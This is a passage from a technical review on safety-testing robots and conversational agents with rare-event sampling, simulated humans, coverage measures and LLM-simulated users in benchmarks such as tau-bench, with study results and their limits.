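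Suppose the robot has a second fault that the tester doesn't know about. The robot hits the user's hand whenever the user reaches across its arm, which happens in two meals out of 100,000. If q never includes this movement, the estimate stays at one in 100,000 and the calculated error stays at 10%, although the true rate is three in 100,000.

Giving every situation some chance of appearing satisfies the condition for an *unbiased* estimate, one that is right on average over many repeated tests. That may not help a tester who runs the test once. If q includes the reaching movement once in 100,000 runs, there is a 99.7% chance that it won't appear in 300 runs and the estimate will be too low. In the other 0.3% of tests, a single collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 150, which is far too high.

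Drawing some scenarios from the real distribution limits the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from p, no weight can exceed 10. But the tester still needs many ordinary runs to see a rare failure that nobody suspected. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a mixture of distributions to cover several separate kinds of failure. In numerical examples, the method accurately estimated probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, and its advantage over two other methods grew as failures became rarer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, which matters because testers can run only so many tests before a release.

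### Speed-ups and how far to trust them

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict which disturbances are dangerous. Their method, deep importance sampling, then finds the most probable points in the dangerous regions and draws new scenarios around them. In one test, a car cut in ahead of an automated car while another followed close behind. The automated car crashed in about two runs out of 100,000. To estimate that rate with a relative error of 20%, plain sampling needed about 431,000 runs and the new method about 179,000. This 2.4-fold speed-up is modest, given the work of training the network and finding the points.

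The second test added random noise to every pixel of an image of a traffic sign and estimated how often a recognition program would misread it. The reported speed-up over plain sampling was 43-fold. With less noise, and so rarer errors, it was 659-fold, but the researchers calculated how many runs plain sampling would have needed rather than doing them. The accuracy of the result is also hard to check, because the new method estimated the error rate at about two in a million and plain sampling had produced only one error in 100,000 images. The researchers stopped looking for dangerous points after finding 100, which took 72 hours, though they knew there were many more. Their sampling could therefore have the same weakness as the test that hardly ever included the reaching movement.

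Two variants in the same study deliberately overestimate the risk. They needed fewer runs than the main method, but their estimates were 2.5 to 14 times the reference value. For a release decision, an estimate that is reliably too high may be more useful than one that might be too low. But the variants are guaranteed to overestimate only if making a dangerous disturbance larger never makes it safe. People can easily violate this condition, since someone who steps far enough may cross the robot's path and end up out of its way.

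The largest speed-ups come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. Most of the time, the other cars drive as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability the program has learned. The program records how much more likely each move was than in ordinary traffic and reduces the weight of any resulting crash in proportion.

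Learning when to make these moves is hard because almost nothing dangerous happens during most of a drive. Feng and colleagues therefore discard the time steps in which a crash isn't close and connect the remaining ones. In a preliminary experiment, where the goal was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The program then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

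When the goal is to estimate the crash rate, the reward penalises crashes with large weights, because a few of these can make the estimate unstable. Because of this penalty, when the program trained on runs from its own current test traffic, crashes became more frequent during training but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed way of driving. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

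| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the researchers compared the weighted crash rates with those from 234 million plain simulated drives, and they agreed within the precision of the test. At a crash rate of 1.58 in ten million, those drives contain only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about 16%, and the comparisons of separate crash types are even less certain. Even so, this is a much better check than Arief and colleagues could make for traffic signs.

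In the track tests, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual traffic. Nobody could drive it 25 million times to check the estimated crash rate, and an unusual kind of crash could easily not occur in 156 tests. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimated rates don't account for dangers such as bad weather.

More recent work tests commercial systems and robots that share a workspace with people. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial self-driving truck system using adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model that generates failures. Both methods found failures where plain sampling had found none. The study then looks for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which could help engineers trace the cause. Earlier demonstrations used simpler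 driving programs, like the one in the crosswalk example, so this is useful evidence that the search still works on a mature product.

For a robot arm next to a person, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) divides the rare event into two more common ones. The robot predicts a region that should contain the person's body and moves only where it expects no contact. A dangerous contact therefore requires a wrong prediction, F, and then a collision, D:

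P(D) = P(F) × P(D given F)

The researchers use recorded human motions to measure how often predictions are wrong. To measure how often a wrong prediction leads to contact, they replay each one with the person at random positions around the robot and the arm at random points in its task. As a made-up example, if one prediction in 1,000 is wrong and one wrong prediction in 100 leads to contact, the combined probability is one in 100,000. Estimating each part to within 10% takes about 100,000 motions and 10,000 replays, far fewer than the ten million runs needed to estimate the combined probability directly, although the combined error is about 14%. The result depends on where the simulated person stands, so the researchers recommend matching the positions to the expected workplace. People who spend more time close to the arm will face a higher risk.

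### The probabilities are assumptions

Every figure in this section depends on p(x), which testers take from expert judgement or recorded behaviour. The 37 crashes on the simulated highway show that a short calculation can reproduce the result of a long one. Both calculations used the same model of human driving, so their agreement doesn't show whether real drivers behave as the model assumes. Feng and colleagues argue that their results can represent real-world safety because the model comes entirely from recorded driving. Recorded driving is a reasonable basis for modelling ordinary traffic, but crashes depend on rare behaviour, and any recording contains few examples of it.

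Small errors also compound, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a failure needs 20 particular movements in a row, and people make each one 10% more often than in the model, the failure is nearly seven times (1.1²⁰) as likely as calculated. The same errors can make adaptive stress testing rank the wrong failure as most likely. Koren and colleagues point out that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

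If users stop watching the robot after its release, more simulation with the old probabilities will only produce a more precise wrong answer.

Importance sampling lets the tester try other probabilities without new runs. The tester has already recorded which runs failed, so after a change in p, only the weights need recalculating. The tester can use the same 75 drops to estimate the failure rate for users who forget often and for users who hardly ever forget. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single number with a 10% error. However, recalculating the weights can't help with behaviour that the simulated person never showed.

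### Likelihood or diversity

Diversity search doesn't use p(x), so it avoids these assumptions. The tester still chooses limits for each parameter, but doesn't have to estimate how often a user forgets the water. This makes the search useful early in development, before anyone has watched people use the robot. It also finds failures that a search for the most likely failure would miss. In the reward formula above, reaching any failure earns the same reward of 0, so a likely spill on the counter scores higher than a less likely spill over the user's arm unless the tester defines failure more narrowly.

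However, an archive gives no failure rate, and adding probabilities afterwards only partly fixes this. Suppose the makers learn that 1% of meals involve a long reach and two to three litres of water, and the archive's cell for those meals contains a dropped pot. The cell stores only the worst scenario that the search found, so the robot may drop the pot in nearly all such meals or in very few. Those meals could therefore add anywhere between zero and one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

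Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that individual failures and an overall failure rate are both incomplete, because neither shows which starting situations are safe. They propose mapping the region in which the system stays safe, and demonstrate this with a mobile robot that avoids collisions. The number of runs they require follows the same calculation as the 3/n rule, so after 2,995 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the starting points in the region lead out of it. To convert that share of starting points into a share of meals, the tester again needs to know how often people create each situation.

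The tester can also combine the two approaches by using an archive with many kinds of failure as a starting point for choosing q. This is a good starting point because the tester can make sure that each known kind appears often in the simulated meals. For example, if the archive contains a collision with a hand, the tester can choose q so that the hand movement that led to it is common. The estimate still misses any failure that neither search has found, and its accuracy depends on how well p describes the people who will use the robot.

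## Simulating the people a robot will meet

A simulated test can find only the failures that its simulated people can cause. If the kitchen robot's simulated user always empties the pot, no search will find the boiling-water accident, however many kitchens it tries. Models of people range from fixed scripts to programs that generate a worker with a job and a route, and each leaves out some of what people do.

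### Fixed scripts

A script fixes where the simulated person walks and when they reach for something. Every robot then faces the same behavior, which makes comparisons fair, but the simulated person can't react to the robot.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 13 scripted tasks in which a robot arm works with a person. The person plays one of three roles. An *instructor* uses gestures or a demonstration to show the robot what to do, a *collaborator* hands over objects or moves them jointly with the robot, and an *intruder* disrupts the task. A language model writes the scripts, and a motion generator turns them into body movements. Only 786 of 2,000 generated runs passed the researchers' checks.

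Liu and colleagues trained three robot policies on these tasks. The best success rate was 53% with instructors and 50% with collaborators, but all three policies succeeded only 10% of the time with intruders. With ten test runs per task, small differences between the policies mean little, but the drop with intruders is large. With instructors, the robots failed by misreading a gesture or starting before it was finished. With collaborators, they often chose the right movement but made it too early or too late. After an intruder interfered, they often continued with the original plan and came unsafely close to the person.

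The researchers fixed the intruders' movements beforehand, so the 10% describes robots facing someone who does not react to them. Liu and colleagues say that people should not treat the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation. Training with the scripted intruders still seems to teach robots something useful about people. A physical arm trained on a few real demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, while one that had first trained on the simulated tasks succeeded in 13.

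### Agents with beliefs and goals

A *belief-desire-intention agent* chooses its actions using its beliefs, its desires and a library of plans. For example, a simulated user who believes that the vegetables are ready and wants to eat might choose the plan "empty the pot, then serve".

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) uses software agents to write tests. Separate agents represent the person, the sensors and the robot's code, and another agent starts them by giving them beliefs, such as that the person wants two table legs and then gets bored. The program records what the agents do, removes the robot's part and uses the rest to test the real robot code in a detailed simulator.

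The researchers compared this method with two others. *Model checking* exhaustively searches a simplified diagram of the interaction for a sequence of events with a stated property, such as the robot reaching the table within a minute, and that sequence becomes a test. The other strings human actions together at random.

In the manufacturing task, a robot hands a person four table legs, one at a time. It may let go of a leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is holding it. The results table shows how many of each method's 160 tests revealed a violation.

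| Requirement | Random | Model checking | Belief-desire-intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of the leg if the person isn't ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the belief-desire-intention tests were the most effective, since only they revealed violations of the third requirement. But the difference between two violations in 160 tests and none could easily be due to chance. Random tests were by far the best at revealing violations of the last requirement, the only one of the four that the researchers class as a safety requirement. A simulated person who behaves senselessly may trigger faults that a sensible one rarely does, so it is worth testing with both.

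Sensible behaviour matters more when a failure occurs late in the task. None of the random tests had a person ask for four legs and be ready to take even one, but both other methods produced 24 such tests. The belief-desire-intention tests also quickly covered 92% of the robot's code, the most of the three methods.

In the second task, home care, a robot fetched food and checked the fridge in a flat shared by a person with limited mobility and a small dog. The belief-desire-intention tests again covered the most code, 86%, but all three methods found violations of every requirement. When the robot hit the dog, the robot fell over and could not get up, which ended the task whatever the person did. Writing the agents for this task took about three hours, compared with five and a half for model checking.

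These agents can follow only the plans that somebody has written for them. For example, the simulated person can get bored because the researchers thought to include boredom. The researchers also generated every test before the simulation began, so the simulated person could not respond to what the robot did. Araiza-Illan and colleagues planned later work in which the agents would react during the simulation.

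### Noisily rational people

Robotics researchers often assume that people usually choose good actions and sometimes worse ones. In this *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is how much the action helps the person reach their goal:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose the kitchen robot's user can empty the pot at once (value 2), serve the vegetables first and empty it later (value 1), or walk off and leave it (value 0).

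| β | Empty at once | Empty later | Walk off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

With β = 0.5, the user walks off in almost one meal in five, and with β = 5 in about one in 22,000.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reason for using this formula. If a tester knows only how well a person does on average, the formula gives the probabilities that add the fewest assumptions, and each level of average performance corresponds to one value of β. A tester can't find β from people's choices alone, because doubling every Q and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating β requires a task in which the Q values are already known.

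The formula makes mistakes rarer as their consequences get worse, which describes forgetting poorly. Suppose the tester lowers the value of walking off from 0 to −2 because boiling water is dangerous. At β = 0.5, the chance that the simulated user walks off falls from 19% to 8%. A real user who has forgotten the water doesn't weigh the danger at all. If the tester applies the formula separately to each reminder, mistakes are also independent. A user with a 19% chance of ignoring a reminder would ignore three in a row in only 0.6% of meals, but a user on the phone in another room will miss all three.

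A user may also have a reason for an apparent mistake, such as keeping the water to make soup. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that richer models should include people's reasons for acting, because preferences alone don't capture those reasons.

The model also has trouble with continuous movement. If passing a chair on the left is as good as passing it on the right, a person should have a 50% chance of choosing each side. But if the program lists two nearly identical paths on the left and one on the right, the formula gives the left a 67% chance. *LESS is More* (Bobu and Scobee, 2020) proposes a version that accounts for how similar the paths are, and reports that it explained people's behaviour better in a user study. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the mismatch between the standard model and real behaviour as a bottleneck for human-robot interaction,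 particularly when people and robots collaborate.

Many robots use the same formula to infer what a person wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that a robot that assumes too high a β, meaning it expects the person to choose the best action more reliably than they do, becomes overconfident and draws poor conclusions from the person's mistakes. A test won't reveal this problem if the simulated person has the same β that the robot assumes. Testers should therefore vary β, and preferably include some simulated people who don't follow the formula.

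### Models learned from recordings

Researchers can train a neural network to imitate recorded human behaviour instead of writing rules for it. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compares several such networks with simpler models, using recordings of traffic on German motorways. Three of the simpler models were standard driving rules fitted to the recordings, and two others produced random acceleration and steering.

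The table shows how often each simulated driver crashed and how much its driving differed from the recordings. The difference is an average over speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front and relative speed.

| Simulated driver | Crash rate | Difference from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps rules | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß rules | 0% | 0.29 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 0.06% | 0.31 |
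| Simple neural network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts a range of actions | 49% | 0.10 |
| Network that tracks nearby cars over time | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wilder steering | 98% | 0.06 |

By this measure, the most lifelike driver was a network that crashed 63% of the time, and both random drivers were more lifelike than any set of rules. The measure compares each quantity separately, so it can't detect that a car is going at a normal speed in the wrong direction. The networks probably crash because a small error puts the car in a situation absent from the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

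Jiang and colleagues compared these models as partners for training a robot. They trained one self-driving policy with each of the eight models, then tested every policy with separately fitted versions of all eight. They did the same for a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, using six models of the person. No measure of similarity to real people consistently identified the best training partner. In the handover task, the model that scored best on the Fréchet distance, a widely used measure, was the worst training partner of the six in every configuration tried.

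Training with the driver model used in the test wasn't always best either. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, five policies trained with different drivers earned more reward than the one trained with that model. Policies trained with the crash-prone networks generally did well among rule-following drivers, but policies trained with rule-following drivers did worse among the networks. The researchers suggest that difficult partners prepare a robot better as long as their behaviour has some structure, since training with random drivers worked poorly.

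No real people took part in the training or the tests, so "best" here means the highest average reward with simulated partners. The study can't show which policy would do best on a real motorway, but it does show that a robot's score can depend heavily on the choice of human model. A developer who trained and tested a robot only with rule-following drivers could get a good score that would fall with different drivers. Testers should run the same robot with several human models and treat large differences between the results as a warning.

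Simulated people can behave in awkward and even unlikely ways when the goal is to find failures. To estimate how often a robot will fail, though, they need to make mistakes about as often as real people do. Closely matching real people's speed or distance doesn't show that they do.

### People written by language models

Models trained on large amounts of text and images have learned from descriptions of what people do in kitchens and warehouses. Testers can use these models to simulate people suited to a given setting without programming each one.

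*Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents RVSG, a method developed with the manufacturer PAL Robotics. The researchers give GPT-4.1 a labelled map of a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that the test should make the robot violate, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model describes a scene, assigns a job to each of two workers and picks points on the map for them to walk through. Another program, HuNavSim, moves the workers and makes them react to the robot and to each other. After each run, GPT-4.1 receives the results and revises the workers' routes to make the violation worse.

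Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with a version that had no feedback from earlier runs. When the goal was to break the distance requirement, RVSG cut the robot's average distance from the nearest object by 53% to 80%, depending on the route. The average number of times the robot hit a person rose from 0.7 to 8.0 on one route, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. Slowing the robot down was much harder, and the workers invented for that purpose lengthened its journeys by only 2% to 7%.

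RVSG's written descriptions were more varied than the other version's in all 15 combinations of route and requirement, but its simulated movements were more varied in only seven. When the requirement was a close approach, the movements were less varied on every route. A worker "checking a delivery" and one "looking for a lost tool" may walk the same path into the robot's way, so testers should measure how varied the simulated people's actions are.

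The comparison was between two versions of one program, so it gives no evidence that real warehouse workers behave like this. *PACT* (2026) does include a comparison with real people. It gives each of ten simulated household members a personality, a routine and a memory of past behaviour, and its protocol compares their intentions with those that real participants reported over several days. The memory is useful because it lets behaviour develop over time. However, matching intentions doesn't show that simulated people make the same mistakes as real ones. A simulated person can intend to cook at six o'clock, as a real person would, but never forget the water.

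### Simulated bodies for touch and care

A robot that washes or dresses people has to touch them, so its tests must simulate a person's body as well as their decisions. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates such tests from short written requests, such as "scratch a person's right forearm". A language model sets the numbers that define a three-dimensional body's shape and posture, places the body on furniture, positions the robot and writes code for the robot's movement. At each stage, a second model checks the result and flags what needs correcting.

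The method produced 50 care scenes without human help. All of them needed at least one correction, and they took 16 rounds of checking on average. The corrections have to work across stages, since a plausible posture can put the target out of the robot's reach. In a bathing task on 100 simulated bodies, the robot with the full system could reach every planned point on all the bodies. Without the program that coordinates the stages, it could do so on 57% of them, and without any checking, on none.

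Wang and colleagues then trained a robot entirely on simulated people and tested it on 12 real people. The robot wiped each participant's back and legs with a towel and scratched a forearm. The table shows the average share of target points it reached.

| Task | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moves once | 92% | 63% |

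Moving the arm did not change the average in simulation, but lowered it by 16 percentage points with real people. The simulated arm shifted by about 2–3 cm, while each participant chose how far to move, so the simulated movement may have been too small or too regular. The researchers suggest adding moving people to the training, which had not included them.

The figures measure whether the robot reached its targets, so a scratch that pressed too hard would count as a success. The simulated bodies don't deform when touched, and the robot's policy doesn't use force measurements. The system also covers only people who are sitting or lying down. It is useful for developing care robots, but a test for injury would need simulated bodies that deform and a limit on force.

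### Measuring coverage of human behaviour

Once testers have a human model, they can ask how much of human behaviour their tests have covered. *Code coverage* is the share of the robot's program that ran during testing. A similar measure for the human model is the share of its plans or states that the tests have used. Both measure only what was programmed, so they miss anything the programmers didn't think of. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If the car has no code for this, code coverage won't direct testers to it, and neither will requirements coverage if no written requirement mentions it.

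In *Situation coverage* (2015), Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed measuring the range of situations that a robot has met in testing. Testers list the features of a situation, such as the layout, the people and what they are doing, and count the combinations they have tested. A program can then generate tests for the missing combinations. Lesage and Alexander's *SASSI* applies the idea to an industrial robot and its operator. Requirements coverage remains more common, at least for self-driving cars. Of the 26 publications reviewed in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), 12 used requirements coverage and six used situation coverage.

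Suppose the kitchen robot's makers choose five attributes, each with four levels from low to high:

- the distance to the stove
- the amount of water left in the pot
- how close the user stands to the arm
- how fast the user moves
- how experienced the user is with the robot

That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The goal of *pairwise testing* is to include every combination of levels for each pair of attributes. Five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 to cover. Each test covers ten of them, and 16 well-chosen tests cover them all. In the table, the row gives the distance to the stove, the column gives the amount of water, and the three numbers in each cell give the levels for closeness, speed and experience.

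| Distance | Water 1 | Water 2 | Water 3 | Water 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

The bottom right cell combines the most distant stove with the fullest pot, so these 16 tests would include the dropped pot. But in that test the user stands as far from the arm as possible, so nobody gets scalded. A scald requires a specific combination of three attributes, and 16 tests cover only a quarter of the 640 such combinations. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests.

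### Why coverage doesn't mean safety

Running all 1,024 combinations would still test only the attributes on the list, which is a guess about what matters. The list leaves out children, dogs and a second person who moves the pot while the user is away. The levels are also a guess, since a fault might appear only at a distance between levels 3 and 4.

Testers can also raise a coverage figure by using broader categories. In the table-leg task, Araiza-Illan and colleagues counted about 6,500 combinations of human and robot behaviour and merged them into 14 groups. The 160 belief-desire-intention tests covered all 14 groups, but they could have covered at most 160 of the original combinations, or about 2.5%.

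There is little evidence so far that aiming for situation coverage finds more faults than random testing. In the 2019 car study, which used deliberately planted faults, it did only very slightly better. Proma and Alexander, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, found no advantage for a car at a junction. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify how much confidence to place in a coverage figure. Measuring coverage may be most useful for showing what testers have left out, as the empty cells of an archive do.

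A list of fixed attributes also doesn't capture how people change as they get used to the robot. The table has a level for an experienced user, but what that user does depends on what happened at earlier meals. If every test starts with a new simulated person, no habits can develop. Testers could instead simulate a long series of meals with the same user, if they have some evidence of how people's habits change.

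### Which people the models represent

Models of people tend to represent those who were easiest to record. Jiang and colleagues used handover data from 13 pairs of people and kept only the 12 right-handed pairs, so a robot trained on these recordings gets no examples of left-handed givers. The participants in the GenPHRI trials were 18 to 35 years old, with an average age of 22, but robots that wash people are mainly for those who can't easily wash themselves. Older skin may tear more easily, and a person with a tremor or a stiff joint moves differently from a student asked to shift an arm once.

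A scenario can name a group of people that its model doesn't represent. The home-care test was about a person with limited mobility, but the program only chose which of five requests that person made, so the disability didn't affect how they moved or how quickly they could get out of the way. Adding random errors to a model of a rational adult also doesn't produce a model of a child, because a child may want to run at the robot or grab its arm, and the adult model doesn't include those goals.

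*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can judge how a robot should behave around people. It describes the difficulty of obtaining scenes from a robot's viewpoint that include people of different ages, and it uses generated images for 1,812 of its 2,035 scenes. Generated images can fill gaps in a collection, but they may repeat whatever the image model has learned about how older or disabled people look and behave.

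Testers should report results separately for each group the robot is meant to serve. If children make up 5% of the people around a robot, an overall failure rate of about 2% could combine a rate of 1% with adults and 20% with children.

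## Simulated users for conversational and tool-using agents

A conversational agent interacts with users only through text, so a language model can play the user in tests, without a simulated body or kitchen. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight. In 2026, two research groups tested whether simulated users act like people by having real people take the simulator's role.

### One test from start to finish

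Both groups used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. In one of its retail tasks, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Lost in Simulation*, a customer has received a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. The customer wants a similar keyboard with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The test then runs as follows:

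1. The user simulator receives this description, with general instructions to reveal the details gradually and not to invent any. The agent doesn't see the description.
2. The agent receives the shop's written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders.
3. The two models converse. The agent has to establish who the customer is, find the order, search the stock and make the exchange.
4. The simulator ends the conversation once its goal is met.
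5. The oracle compares the final database with the one correct result. If the task requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund, the oracle also searches the agent's messages for that text.

An agent fails if it overlooks a suitable keyboard and exchanges only the thermostat. The customer may still be satisfied, because customers can't see what is in stock.

Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, when they completed fewer than half of these tasks. On *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the model GLM-5.2 completed 89.3% of the airline tasks and 81.6% of the retail tasks. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the language and the simulator have changed.

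As agents fail less often, the simulator's mistakes account for more of the remaining failures. Two reviewers read each conversation in a set from *τ²-bench*, a 2025 successor to τ-bench, and found simulator errors in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The errors made the task impossible in 12% of all the retail conversations and 13% of all the airline ones. If 12% of conversations fail whatever the agent does, a perfect agent scores 88% and succeeds on eight attempts in a row only about 36% of the time.

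*τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later member of the same family, did much better. Two annotators with customer service experience checked 194 conversations and found errors of this serious kind in only four. But reviewers in such checks look for departures from the instructions. They would find nothing wrong with a simulated customer who follows the instructions and stays polite through every mistake the agent makes, even if few real customers are so patient.

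### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task once, so the researchers could measure how much groups of people differ. They also had 31 language models play the same customers.

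To compare the models with the people, they built the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- *communication style*, such as the length and politeness of messages
- *information pattern*, or how much users reveal and how early
- *clarification*, or how often users express doubt, ask questions or push back
- *error reaction*, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach
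- *outcome calibration*, or how closely the agent's success rates match those with people
- *evaluative alignment*, or how closely the ratings of the agent match people's ratings

Each of the first four averages several measured habits. If M is the model's value for a habit and H is the people's, the score for that habit is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the gap between the two success rates in each band, and averaged the gaps. They call this average the calibration error and subtract it from 1 to get the score.

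The table shows the results for four of the simulators. The column for people compares each group of participants with the others.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
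| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Evaluative alignment | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Stronger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. The two Gemini models are one example, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. More capable models tended to do better only in the GPT series. Training a model specially for the role didn't close the gap either. UserLM-8B, one of four such models in the study, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user.

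The conversations help explain the scores. In one task, a customer returns an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode without putting them in a sentence, answered "I am not sure" when asked about the order, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same role, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The person typed "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

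Simulated users also tended to rate the agent too highly. People and the language models rated the agent in a survey after each conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for resemblance to a human and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task completion.

The researchers tried telling a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration error also worsened, from 0.18 to 0.29. With only 50 tasks and one prompt, the test doesn't rule out that another prompt would work better.

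The index gives all six components equal weight, so a tester who mainly wants a trustworthy success rate should look at the outcome score first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, but its index was 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo had a higher index, 62.1, despite a calibration error of 0.339.

Some of the behavioural scores are also rough. The researchers counted words and phrases in all of a user's messages, so the "error reaction" score includes reactions to things other than errors. They kept only conversations in which a GPT-5 judge found that the participant had played the part well enough. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This screening, which real customers don't go through, may have removed the most erratic participants from the comparison.

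### When people and the oracle disagree

The researchers also used the survey to check the oracle. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it scored as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the pass/fail score misses most of what users care about. That seems right, but users can also be wrong about the outcome. A customer whose thermostat alone was exchanged has no way to know that the agent missed the keyboard. Conversely, an agent that correctly refuses a refund under the shop's rules passes, even though the customer doesn't get the refund. An earlier audit also found errors in some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring. A tester needs both the score and the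 users' judgments, and should read a sample of the conversations where the two differ.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Seshadri and colleagues studied how well simulated users represent different groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. GPT-4o served as the agent throughout and also as the simulated user in the comparison with people.

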